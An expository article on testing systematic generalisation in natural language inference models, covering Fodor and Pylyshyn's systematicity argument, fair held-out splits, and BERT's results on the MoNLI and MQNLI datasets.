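# Behavioural and structural tests of systematic generalisation in natural language inference models

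## What does it mean for an inference model to be systematic?

In natural language inference (NLI), a task in computational linguistics, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. An NLI model is systematic if its ability to handle some sentences comes with the ability to handle others that share the same parts. Researchers usually test for this by keeping certain combinations of words out of the training data and then scoring the model's answers on them. A high score shows that the answers follow a regular pattern, but it is much less clear what it shows about how the model computes them.

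Most of the models in this literature learned the task from two collections of labelled pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released one of them, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It contains 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each of three labels. In the example from their instructions, the caption is "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, provided that both sentences describe the same photo. Without that assumption, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic could contradict each other or could describe two different boats. The labels record what ordinary readers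 would conclude, which is a looser standard than logical consequence, and readers sometimes disagree. Four more workers labelled a tenth of the pairs, and all five labels agreed in 58 per cent of those cases.

The second collection, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing, including telephone calls and travel guides. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), who introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that the only hard machine learning problem in NLI is extracting good representations of sentence meaning. If so, a high score would be evidence that a model has such representations. A baseline that Bowman and colleagues had already published gives reason to doubt this. A simple classifier reached 78.2 per cent on the SNLI test set, where always guessing the most common label gets about 34 per cent,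 using features such as the number of words the two sentences share and which premise words occur alongside which hypothesis words.

### Negation and the direction of entailment

Some NLI labels follow a rule. If we replace a word in a sentence with a hypernym (a more general word, as "move" is to "dance") or a hyponym (a more specific one), the original and new sentences form an NLI pair. Its label depends on whether the new word is more general or more specific and on whether the replaced word is in the scope of "not".

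| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She danced | She moved | entailment |
| She moved | She danced | neutral |
| She did not dance | She did not move | neutral |
| She did not move | She did not dance | entailment |

Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, give the general definition. The notation *a* ≤ *b* means that *a* is at least as specific as *b* (for words) or that *a* entails *b* (for sentences). A context *f*, which one can picture as a sentence with a gap in it, is monotone if *a* ≤ *b* guarantees *f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*), and antitone if *a* ≤ *b* guarantees *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*a*). Antitone contexts, such as "She did not ...", are more often called downward monotone. "Every" is downward monotone in its first slot and monotone in its second, so "Every aardvark sees a hyena" entails both "Every brave aardvark sees a hyena" and "Every aardvark sees a carnivore".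 Two reversals cancel out. "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food" entails "No aardvark without a sense of smell can find food", because "without" reverses the direction of entailment and "no" reverses it again.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset entirely by swapping a word for a more general or more specific one, in sentences with and without "not". If three children are not holding plants, it follows that they are not holding flowers; the reverse pair is neutral. The pattern is useful because the right label depends on two independent facts, how the words relate and whether a negation covers them, and on one rule for combining those facts. A reader who has the facts and the rule can label a pair about elms and trees as easily as one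 about flowers and plants. But a reader could also label the flowers pair correctly from a stored entry that gives the label for those two words, in that order, with "not". Both methods give the same label for every pair that has an entry.

### BERT

Geiger and colleagues examined BERT most closely. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced this network in *BERT* as a general-purpose starting point for language tasks. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. For NLI, the input is a single sequence made up of a special classification token (CLS), the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a second separator. In BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers, and the sequence then passes through twelve layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors for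 all the tokens. The plants and flowers pair has 17 tokens, if every word is a single token and the full stops are ignored, so the layers compute 17 × 12 = 204 vectors for it.

The label comes from just one of them, the CLS vector of the last layer. Call it *C*. An output layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, with one row for each label, and converts the three resulting scores into probabilities:

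*p* = softmax(*CW*ᵀ)

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network processes about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, learning to predict hidden or altered tokens and whether one passage really followed another. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights, adds *W*, and adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples of the target task. With three labels, *W* has 2,304 parameters, compared with 110 million from pretraining. On MNLI, BERT-base reached 84.6 per cent, about twenty points above the baseline of Williams and colleagues that adds up word vectors.

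This design has no dedicated place for the relation between "plants" and "flowers". If the network computes that relation at all, its location among the 204 vectors depends on training, and a researcher has to find it. The search need not be limited to the final CLS vector. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that is missing from that vector.

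### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The idea of systematicity comes from a dispute about human minds. In the 1980s connectionists proposed to model cognition with networks of many simple units joined by weighted connections. These networks were the ancestors of BERT. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks could at best show how a brain implements what they called a Classical system. A Classical system represents thoughts with symbols that have parts, much as sentences do, and operates on the symbols according to their structure.

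Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence was that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might understand one and not the other, since any entry can be learned without the rest. They could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since learning "cat" doesn't help with learning "deciduous conifer". Systematicity concerns what a speaker can do with words they already know, so a fair test of it has to use familiar words.

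Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that structure explains systematicity. If sentences consist of words and phrases, and the same phrase can fill either slot beside "loves", then anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". If each sentence were an unanalysable whole, there would be no reason to expect this. Thought shows the same pattern, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so they concluded that mental representations have parts too. Their argument also requires that a word make roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. Otherwise, knowing the words in one sentence would not be enough to understand another that recombines them, just as knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not enough to understand the idiom "kicked the bucket".

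They then extended the point to inference, and this version is the closest to NLI. A mind that concludes *P* from "*P* and *Q* and *R*" will also conclude *P* from "*P* and *Q*". On the Classical account, both inferences use the same operation, detaching a conjunct. In a network whose nodes stand for whole thoughts, the node for the longer premise has no structural relation to the node for the shorter one. A mind built this way could therefore simplify conjunctions of three or five members but never of two or four, or simplify only premises it acquired on a particular day. A model that reversed entailments under "not" for plants and flowers but failed to do so for trees and elms would have the same kind of gap.

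Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that would explain why every mind is systematic, which is not quite the same as predicting that networks will fail certain tests. They granted that one could build a network with a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl", but objected that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make the same point with a language of exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. Speakers who stored a bare list of the four would use the language flawlessly, and the list might even be the most efficient way to store it. But it would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and none has only three.

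Critics have raised two objections to the argument. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already proposed ways of putting structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divides the two camps. If they are right, a neural network may have internal structure, and researchers must investigate whether each one does. The other objection is that structure does not ensure systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, takes up the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a machine may assemble complex representations out of meaningful parts and still lack any systematic relations among the representations it can form. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede a version of this. One can write a symbolic grammar that admits *a* only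 in the first position and *b* and *c* only in the others, though it would be more complicated than the grammar without the restriction. Classical structure therefore makes systematicity the default but does not guarantee it. Finding neat internal parts in an NLI model would still leave open how the model uses them.

### Behaviour and representation

Much of the later work in machine learning cites Fodor and Pylyshyn but measures something they were not arguing about. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* and propose two terms to distinguish the two. Behavioural systematicity is a regular pattern of correct answers across recombined inputs, and it comes in grades depending on how far the test sentences depart from those in training. A model has representational systematicity if it has internal states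 that stand for the parts of the input and general rules that combine those states to produce the answers.

Vegner and colleagues trace the distinction to an older one in linguistics. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it, including false starts and changes of plan. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on the same separation. People stumble over "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but they often do better with more time or a pencil and paper, so Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limits of memory and attention rather than to gaps in the speaker's knowledge.

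The analogy is a good one, but linguists mostly worry that performance understates competence, whereas the worry with a machine learning model that has passed a test is that performance overstates it. Vegner and colleagues borrow an example from animal psychology. An animal sees a pair of items, say two red shapes, and has to choose which of two other pairs goes with it, two blue shapes or a red and a blue. Researchers long took success as proof that the animal grasped the relation of sameness. Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to entropy, roughly the amount of variety in a set of items, which gives the right choice without any reasoning about relations. Performance can also understate a model's competence. A network may contain systematic representations that a later component fails to use, just as an infant who does not search for a hidden toy may be distracted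 rather than ignorant of where it is.

A pass is therefore evidence of systematic representations only if no cruder strategy would also solve the task. If the task does demand systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer systematic representations directly from a pass. Vegner and colleagues are more cautious and hold that only an examination of the representations could prove that they are systematic. They add that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would be a theoretical breakthrough, because it would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge outright. The inference from behaviour to structure is thus itself disputed, and a researcher who assumes it when interpreting a test score is taking one side in that dispute.

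Geiger and colleagues explain the distinction using the three levels of analysis for information-processing systems that David Marr set out in his 1982 book on vision. The computational level concerns which outputs go with which inputs, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that get from one to the other, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery. Looking up a stored entry for each word pair and reversing a relation under "not" are different algorithms, but they can compute the same function on a limited set of sentences. At the implementational level, researchers can inspect every weight and vector in BERT, which they cannot do with a brain, but the algorithm is still hard to identify.

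Behavioural evaluation looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. Structural evaluation examines the model's internal states, or changes them and observes the effect on the output. Potts (2021), in *Causal abstractions of neural networks*, illustrates the difference with three programs that label number words as even or odd. The first labels "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three" correctly, so a test on those five would find no fault. Its code, however, is a table of those five entries with "odd" as the answer to everything else, so it gets "twenty two" wrong. The second program looks up the last word of the number in a table that runs from one to nine, and also answers "odd" by default. It gets "twenty two" and "eighty nine" right but "sixteen" wrong. The third gets "sixteen" right, but someone who sees only its answers can't tell whether it would fail on another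 number. They could find out by reading the code, as with the first two programs.

A fine-tuned BERT has no such code to inspect, only weights and vectors. After fine-tuning on some of the negated pairs in MoNLI, the model that Geiger and colleagues tested correctly labelled most of the others, whose swapped words had never appeared under "not" in its training data. They took this as weak evidence that the model computes the relation between the two words. This leaves open what we can conclude about how a model works when it gets held-out combinations right.

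## How are held-out tests built, and how have NLI models scored on them?

To build a held-out test, the designer identifies a crude method that a model could use to get the right answers, then chooses training and test data so that this method would fail. The crudest method is a lookup table, which stores one answer for each training input and has no answer for any other input. A test set that shares no items with the training set therefore rules it out.

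Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, the first version of their MoNLI paper, describe a model that would pass such a test by memorising a label for each pair of swapped words, with and without "not". If its training data include the plants and flowers pair, it can label a pair of sentences saying that a girl is not buying plants and that she is not buying flowers, although both sentences are new. To rule out this model, the designer has to hold out the words themselves, so that no word swapped in a test pair is also swapped in a negated training pair.

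Researchers had already found this kind of memorisation in a simpler task without sentences. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, studied classifiers that receive two words, such as "cat" and "animal", and decide whether the first entails the second. Their main input was a vector for each word, recording which other words tend to occur near it. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers that were given only the identity of the second word. After seeing many correct pairs ending in "animal", such a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal". On the largest of the five datasets, these classifiers did as well as those with vectors, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). On the next largest, the vectors added only seven points.

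Levy and colleagues responded by dividing the vocabulary into training words and test words and discarding every pair that mixed the two, which removed about half of each dataset. The classifiers could no longer rely on memorised words, but they still had not learned the relation. They accepted mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal" about 94 per cent as often as correct ones. Apparently they had learned to recognise words that typically name a category, regardless of the other word.

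### Fair splits

A designer can also hold out too much. If the training data don't determine the right answers, any learner would have to guess, so failing the test is not evidence of a fault in the model. For example, a model that has never seen a negated pair can't learn how "not" affects entailment. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal criterion for ruling out such tests.

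Their definition applies to tasks that one can solve by working up a tree, in the way one evaluates an arithmetic expression from the innermost brackets outwards. Every node *a* of the tree has a domain, Dom(*a*), which is the set of values it can take. Every node above the leaves also has a function that computes its value from the values of its children *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ:

Func(*a*): Dom(*c*₁) × … × Dom(*c*ₘ) → Dom(*a*)

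The tree, the domains and the functions make up a composition tree. The input fills the leaves, and the value at the root is the answer.

Geiger and colleagues then define a simple learner that is given the shape of the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every node. For each combination of values a node receives from its children, the learner stores the value the node returns. It still relies on lookup, but it has a separate table for each node, so it can handle a new input as long as every step in it appeared in training. A training set is fair if this learner would learn the whole function from it without error. This holds if every function in the tree receives each of its possible inputs in at least one training example. If a neural network fails after fair training, missing data cannot explain the failure, because the training set contained everything a much simpler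 learner needed.

The paper illustrates this with formulas of propositional logic. Each has the form *p* ⇒ *uq*, where *p* and *q* are true (T) or false (F), and *u* is either negation (¬) or ε, which leaves the value unchanged. The conditional ⇒ is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. There are eight such formulas, and Geiger and colleagues put four in the training set and four in the test set.

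| Set | Formula | Value of the right side | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

We can check that the split is fair by going through the operators one at a time. In the training formulas, ε and ¬ each apply once to F and once to T. The conditional takes the truth values of its left and right sides, and the four formulas give it (T, F), (T, T), (F, F) and (F, T), which are all its possible inputs. The simple learner therefore has every entry it needs. For the test formula T ⇒ ¬T, it looks up ¬T, which it memorised from the third training formula, and gets F. It then looks up the conditional with (T, F), which it memorised from the first, and correctly gets F.

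This works because the conditional depends only on the truth value of its right side, not on the symbols that produced it. A true right side can come from ¬F or from εT, and training on one of them is enough. Removing a single training formula, say T ⇒ ¬F, would make the split unfair. The training set would then have no example of negation applied to F, which the learner needs for F ⇒ ¬F, or of a conditional with two true sides, which it needs for T ⇒ εT.

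The same split also rules out some alternative solutions. A lookup table for whole formulas would fail because it contains none of the test items. A model that ignored *q* and remembered only *p* and *u* would label all four training formulas correctly, but it would wrongly answer T to T ⇒ ¬T and F to T ⇒ εT. A fair split does not necessarily rule out such solutions. Training on all eight formulas would be fair, but the lookup table would then pass. The designer therefore has to choose a difficult test and separately check that it is fair.

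### MoNLI

Geiger, Richardson and Potts built MoNLI by hand. They picked a random sentence from the SNLI training set, chose a noun in it, and looked up the noun's hypernyms and hyponyms in the WordNet database. They replaced the noun with one of these only if the new word also occurred in the SNLI training data and gave a natural sentence. Each replacement produced two examples, with the original sentence as the premise in one and the hypothesis in the other. They made the plants and flowers pair and its neutral reverse this way.

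By construction, half of MoNLI's examples are entailments and half are neutral. The 1,202 examples in which the swapped word is in the scope of "not" make up NMoNLI, and the other 1,476 make up PMoNLI. The files that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) released also list each example's two swapped words and their distance in WordNet. The sentences and replacement words all come from SNLI, so a model trained on SNLI can't fail on MoNLI merely because the vocabulary or sentence structure is unfamiliar.

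They first used MoNLI only to test models, all of which had been trained on SNLI alone. Besides BERT, they tested ESIM, which combines recurrent networks with an attention mechanism that aligns the words of the two sentences, and the Decomposable Attention model (DECOMP), which relies mainly on such alignments. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | BERT | ESIM | DECOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
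| SNLI | 90.8 | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| PMoNLI (without "not") | 94.4 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| NMoNLI (with "not") | 2.2 | 39.4 | 16.1 |

A model that gave every NMoNLI pair the same label, either entailment or neutral, would score 50 per cent. BERT scored 2.2 per cent, so far below this that it must have been sensitive to the relation between the swapped words. For nearly every pair, it gave the label that would have been right without "not".

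This might be because the models can't learn how negation works, or just because they saw too few examples. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 pairs in SNLI with "not" or "n't" in both sentences, whereas every NMoNLI pair has negation in both. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, to the training data hardly changed the scores. They thought this was because the MNLI pairs rarely depend on negation reversing an entailment between words. To find out whether the models could learn the reversal, Geiger and colleagues had to train them on examples of it.

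### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a method for working out why a model fails on a challenge dataset, which is one designed to expose a weakness. The researcher takes a model trained on the original dataset, continues its training on a small number of challenge examples, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples from both datasets. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked something that the model could easily learn. If neither score changes, the model itself seems unable to handle the challenge. If accuracy on the original dataset falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the two datasets may differ systematically, for example in how often each label occurs.

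Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes among existing challenge sets for NLI. In one set, each hypothesis ended with "and false is not true", because earlier work had shown that negation words make models more likely to answer "contradiction". Fine-tuning ESIM on just 100 of these examples recovered over 90 per cent of the accuracy it had lost on them, and the model still did well on MNLI. Fine-tuning barely helped on a set with misspelled words, even when they added a component to ESIM that processed words letter by letter.

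A third set tested reasoning about numbers. In one pair, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement in bags of three sizes, and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap on this set with only 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that 35 per cent of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95 per cent of those were labelled neutral. Three simple rules scored above 80 per cent. Success after inoculation is therefore not proof that a model has learned the skill a challenge set was meant to test.

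The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. Liu and colleagues mention a set in which every example is a contradiction, so fine-tuning on it would teach a model to always answer "contradiction". MoNLI is less extreme, but it has no contradictions, so fine-tuning on it could still shift a model away from the mix of labels in SNLI.

### Holding out the words in MoNLI

For the fine-tuning experiment, Geiger and colleagues divided NMoNLI into 1,002 training and 200 test examples, with no swapped word in common. The training examples involve words such as "person", "instrument", "food" and "tree", while the test examples involve "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal". A model that memorised labels for the training word pairs under "not" would therefore have no memorised label for any test pair. About three quarters of the test examples involve just two words, "dog" (88 examples)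 and "building" (64).

The paper describes the split as hard but fair. The models' scores on PMoNLI show that they already have some grasp of the word relations, and the negated training examples show how "not" affects a pair both when the second word is more specific and when it is more general. The models must then apply the same reversal to words that did not appear in the negated training examples. The intended solution, which the paper writes out as a short algorithm called INFER, finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if "not" is present.

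Even with this split, a model could pass by judging which of the two words is more general, without checking whether they are related, a concern Levy and colleagues raised. Every MoNLI pair consists of a word and one of its own hypernyms or hyponyms, so there are no mismatched pairs like "banana" and "animal" to test for this.

Geiger and colleagues then inoculated each model with different amounts of the training data. For each amount they tried a range of training settings and kept the model with the best average accuracy on SNLI and NMoNLI. All the models learned to solve the held-out NMoNLI examples, but ESIM and DECOMP did so at the expense of SNLI. The more they improved on one, the worse they did on the other. BERT managed both. Its accuracy on the NMoNLI test set rose from 2.2 to 90.0 per cent, or 180 of the 200 examples, while its accuracy on SNLI went from 90.8 to 90.5 per cent.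 (These are the figures in the published paper. The first version gave 94.5 per cent for NMoNLI.)

The first version also reports results with parts of BERT's training left out. With pretraining but no training on SNLI, BERT scored 98.5 per cent on the NMoNLI test set after fine-tuning. This is higher than the main result, perhaps because this model had no SNLI accuracy to preserve. The score suggests that BERT may learn relations between words during pretraining. With neither pretraining nor SNLI training, it scored 62.3 per cent. Such a model starts with no knowledge of word meanings and has no way to learn about the test words, so it should do no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues attribute the 12 points above chance to artefacts, accidental regularities in the data that help a model guess the label.

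### MQNLI

In MoNLI there is only one operator, "not", and it has only two relations to act on. Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI) is an artificial dataset in which several operators interact. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018), in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, introduced the sentences, and their 2019 paper added the fair splits. Every sentence follows one template:

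Quantifier – Adjective – Noun – Negation – Adverb – Verb – Quantifier – Adjective – Noun

Each quantifier is "every", "not every", "some" or "no", and the negation is "does not". Each of the other positions has 100 possible words. When an adjective, the adverb or the negation is absent, a special token fills its slot. If the premise and hypothesis have different words in the same slot, then by stipulation neither word entails or excludes the other. The task therefore requires no knowledge of word meanings, and its difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negation and modifiers combine. A program translates both sentences into first-order logic, and a theorem prover then labels the pair, assuming that every noun, verb and phrase applies to something but not to everything.

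A composition tree solves the task by lining up the two sentences slot by slot and computing how each phrase in the premise relates to its counterpart in the hypothesis. The tree uses seven relations, which Geiger and colleagues take from work by Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning.

| Relation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | the same things |
| Entailment | crow, bird | the first is more specific |
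| Reverse entailment | bird, crow | the first is more general |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | nothing is both, and everything is one or the other |
| Alternation | cat, dog | nothing is both, but some things are neither |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | everything is at least one, and some things are both |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | none of the above |

An operator changes the relation between the phrases it combines with, as "not" does when it turns entailment into reverse entailment. In MQNLI the premise and the hypothesis can have different operators in the same slot, so one has to know what each pair of operators does. Geiger and colleagues call this the pair's joint projectivity. If *X* and *Y* stand in relation *R*, and *f* and *g* are the operators that apply to them, then the joint projectivity signature *P*ᶠᐟᵍ is the function that gives the relation between the results:

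relation between *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) = *P*ᶠᐟᵍ(*R*)

The same relation between two nouns can lead to different relations between the phrases containing them, depending on which quantifier goes with which noun. "Animal" is more general than "dog", so the two nouns stand in reverse entailment. When "every animal" is compared with "some dog", the signature for "every" and "some" turns this into entailment, because if every animal eats, then some dog eats (given that there are dogs). When "some animal" is compared with "every dog", the result is reverse entailment, because if every dog eats, then some animal eats, but some animal might eat without every dog eating.

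A full example from the 2019 paper has the premise "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". We can work up the tree from the smaller phrases:

| Premise phrase | Hypothesis phrase | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| happily kicks | kicks | entailment |
| rock | large rock | reverse entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | entailment |
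| happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | alternation |
| tall kid | tall kid | equivalence |
| the whole premise | the whole hypothesis | entailment |

In these sentences an earlier operator always has scope over a later one, so "does not kick some large rock" means "kicks no large rock". A kid can't both do that and happily kick every rock, but could do neither, so the relation in the fourth row is alternation. The quantifiers "every" and "no" then turn alternation back into entailment, because if every tall kid does one of these things, no tall kid does the other.

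A training set is fair only if it includes examples of each joint projectivity signature with every relation that the signature can take as input. Some earlier tests didn't meet this condition. Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema, for example, held out all the pairs that are equivalent by De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, such as one sentence with "all" and another with "no" and a negation. These pairs were the only examples in their data of certain quantifier combinations taking equivalence or negation as input, so the models had no evidence of what those combinations do. By the 2019 definition, the test was therefore unfair, and failing it doesn't show that a model can't generalise systematically.

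The MQNLI tree generates more than 10²⁶ different examples, so many different training sets can be fair. Geiger and colleagues wrote an algorithm that produces fair training sets of varying difficulty. At its hardest setting, the algorithm restricts which phrases can produce a given relation, depending on what stands next to them in the tree. The propositional example had the same kind of restriction, since a true right side always came from ¬F when the left side was true and always from εT when it was false. The hardest setting permits the smallest set of training examples that is still fair, and the easiest permits every example. Geiger and colleagues drew 500,000 training examples from the hardest set and confirmed that the simple learner then labels the test examples perfectly.

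That learner has the correct value at every node, so the neural networks need the same information for a fair comparison. Each training pair therefore came with labels for 11 pairs of smaller phrases as well as for the full sentences. For the example above, the networks had to predict the relation between "rock" and "large rock", between "happily kicks" and "kicks", and so on up the tree.

### Scores on MQNLI

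The 2018 and 2019 papers tested several standard networks. The simplest, CBoW, averages the vectors of the words in each sentence and so loses their order. An LSTM encoder reads each sentence word by word, and a TreeNN combines words into phrases along the sentence's grammatical structure. All three compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two. A fourth, an LSTM with attention, can compare individual words across the two sentences. Geiger and colleagues also built two networks for this task, the CompTreeNN and, in 2019, the CompTreeNTN, which combines phrases with a more powerful function. Both have the aligned tree built into their structure, so they process each premise phrase together with its counterpart from the start.

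The 2018 paper used an ordinary test set of 10,000 examples that did not occur in training. The 2019 paper used the hardest fair split. Geiger, Lu and colleagues later tested BERT and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) on the same split in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The figures are test accuracies in per cent. Those from the 2018 and 2019 papers are averages over five runs.

| Model | Ordinary split | Hardest fair split |
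|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 69.7 | 54.0 |
| LSTM encoder | 95.6 | 52.5 |
| TreeNN | 96.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM with attention | 95.8 | 47.3 |
| CompTreeNN | 99.9 | 80.2 |
| CompTreeNTN | – | 90.3 |
| BiLSTM | – | 46.3 |
| BERT | – | 88.5 |
| BERT without labelled phrases | – | 54.5 |

A shortcut was enough to get most of the way to the 96 per cent on the ordinary split. Early in training, the LSTMs and the TreeNN all plateaued at about 94 per cent, and Geiger and colleagues could work out why because they had generated the data themselves. The networks were using the quantifiers, the negation and which modifier slots were empty, but not which nouns, verbs and modifiers filled the other slots. For example, "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" neither entails nor contradicts "every wild baker sells some rock". But a network that registers only the presence of an adjective, a noun and a verb would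 treat the second sentence as the first with the adverb removed, and so would wrongly label the pair an entailment.

On the test examples that are neutral only because the words differ, the LSTM encoder scored 26.9 per cent, the TreeNN 31.1 and the LSTM with attention 35.7, though the attention model's scores varied widely between runs. These examples were too rare to lower the overall score much. A model could ignore most of the vocabulary and still score 94 per cent, even though the test set shared no items with the training set and so ruled out a lookup table.

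On the hardest fair split in the 2019 paper by Geiger and colleagues, none of the standard networks averaged more than 54 per cent accuracy, where guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33. The LSTM encoder reached 98.4 per cent on its training data and 52.5 on the test. Doubling the length of the vectors made almost no difference. When Geiger and colleagues relaxed the split step by step, adding more of what the test required to the training data, the two tree-structured networks soon reached perfect accuracy. The standard networks improved substantially only when the task had become little more than memorisation, and CBoW did not improve substantially even then, because it has no access to word order. The tree-structured networks were also unreliable on the hardest split, where the CompTreeNN averaged 80.2 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of nearly eight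 points in each direction.

BERT's 88.5 per cent was therefore a surprise, since it has no built-in tree structure and takes the two sentences as one sequence. It does have an advantage over the 2019 networks, which started from random word vectors and took arbitrary tokens as input instead of English words. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used real English words and kept "not every" and "does not" as separate tokens, so that BERT could use what it had learned about them in pretraining.

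They also trained BERT on the full sentence pairs without the labelled phrases, and its accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent, about the level of the standard networks. The 2019 networks had also all failed the hardest split when Geiger and colleagues withheld those labels. Without the labels, the training data no longer meet the definition of fairness, because the simple learner needs the value at every node. The lower score therefore does not show that BERT cannot learn the task.

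## Why is a pass weak evidence about what is inside?

After fine-tuning, BERT labelled 90 per cent of the held-out NMoNLI examples correctly, as we would expect if it works out how the two swapped words relate and reverses that relation under "not". Geiger and colleagues nevertheless regarded such a pass as weak evidence that a model represents the relation, because "there is no formal relationship" between solving a generalisation task and having a particular internal structure. A formal relationship would be something like a theorem that any model with these answers must contain a state for the relation between the words. There can be no such theorem, because a test score only rules out algorithms that give wrong answers on a finite list of inputs. Many functions agree on that list and differ elsewhere, and many algorithms compute each of those functions.

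Geiger and colleagues made stronger claims in the earlier version of the paper, whose title begins *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization*. They argued that a model must have modular internal structure to succeed at very hard generalisation tasks, and said they believed that only such a model could solve theirs. In the same version, they made the remark about the missing formal relationship and conceded that a model without modular structure might somehow pass. The published paper has a more modest title, in which models "partially embed" theories of lexical entailment. In its appendix, they wrote that BERT mostly "mimics the causal dynamics" of INFER, whereas in the earlier version they wrote that it implements a modular representation.

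### Passing NMoNLI without using "not"

The published scores are consistent with several specific alternatives to INFER. The analysis below is an inference from the published tables, and Geiger and colleagues do not report it.

Every NMoNLI pair has "not" in both sentences, so a model trained only on NMoNLI never needs to check for it. It can learn to answer "neutral" if the word substituted in the second sentence is more general and "entailment" if it is more specific, and this rule is right for every training and test example. In the published paper, ESIM scored 98.0 per cent and BERT 96.7 per cent after training on NMoNLI alone. They may have learned what "not" does, but neither the training nor the test required it.

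Testing on PMoNLI would distinguish a model that always reverses the relation, which would get nearly every pair wrong, from one that reverses it only under "not", which would get nearly every pair right. However, the published table gives PMoNLI scores only for models that have not yet been trained on NMoNLI.

For models that learned SNLI first, SNLI accuracy gives some indirect evidence of whether they have started to reverse everything. Few SNLI pairs have "not" in both sentences, so a model that had started to do this should do worse on SNLI. The published paper includes two simpler networks, CBOW and a BiLSTM, and gives these SNLI accuracies in per cent.

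| Model | Before fine-tuning on NMoNLI | After |
|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 |

The losses of 13, 7 and 31 points fit a reversal that is at least partly unconditional. They also fit the possibility that fine-tuning on data without contradictions teaches a model to stop answering "contradiction". About a third of SNLI pairs are contradictions, so a model that never gave that answer but was otherwise unchanged would fall from 87.9 per cent to about 59, close to ESIM's final score. Separate scores for each label would show which explanation is right.

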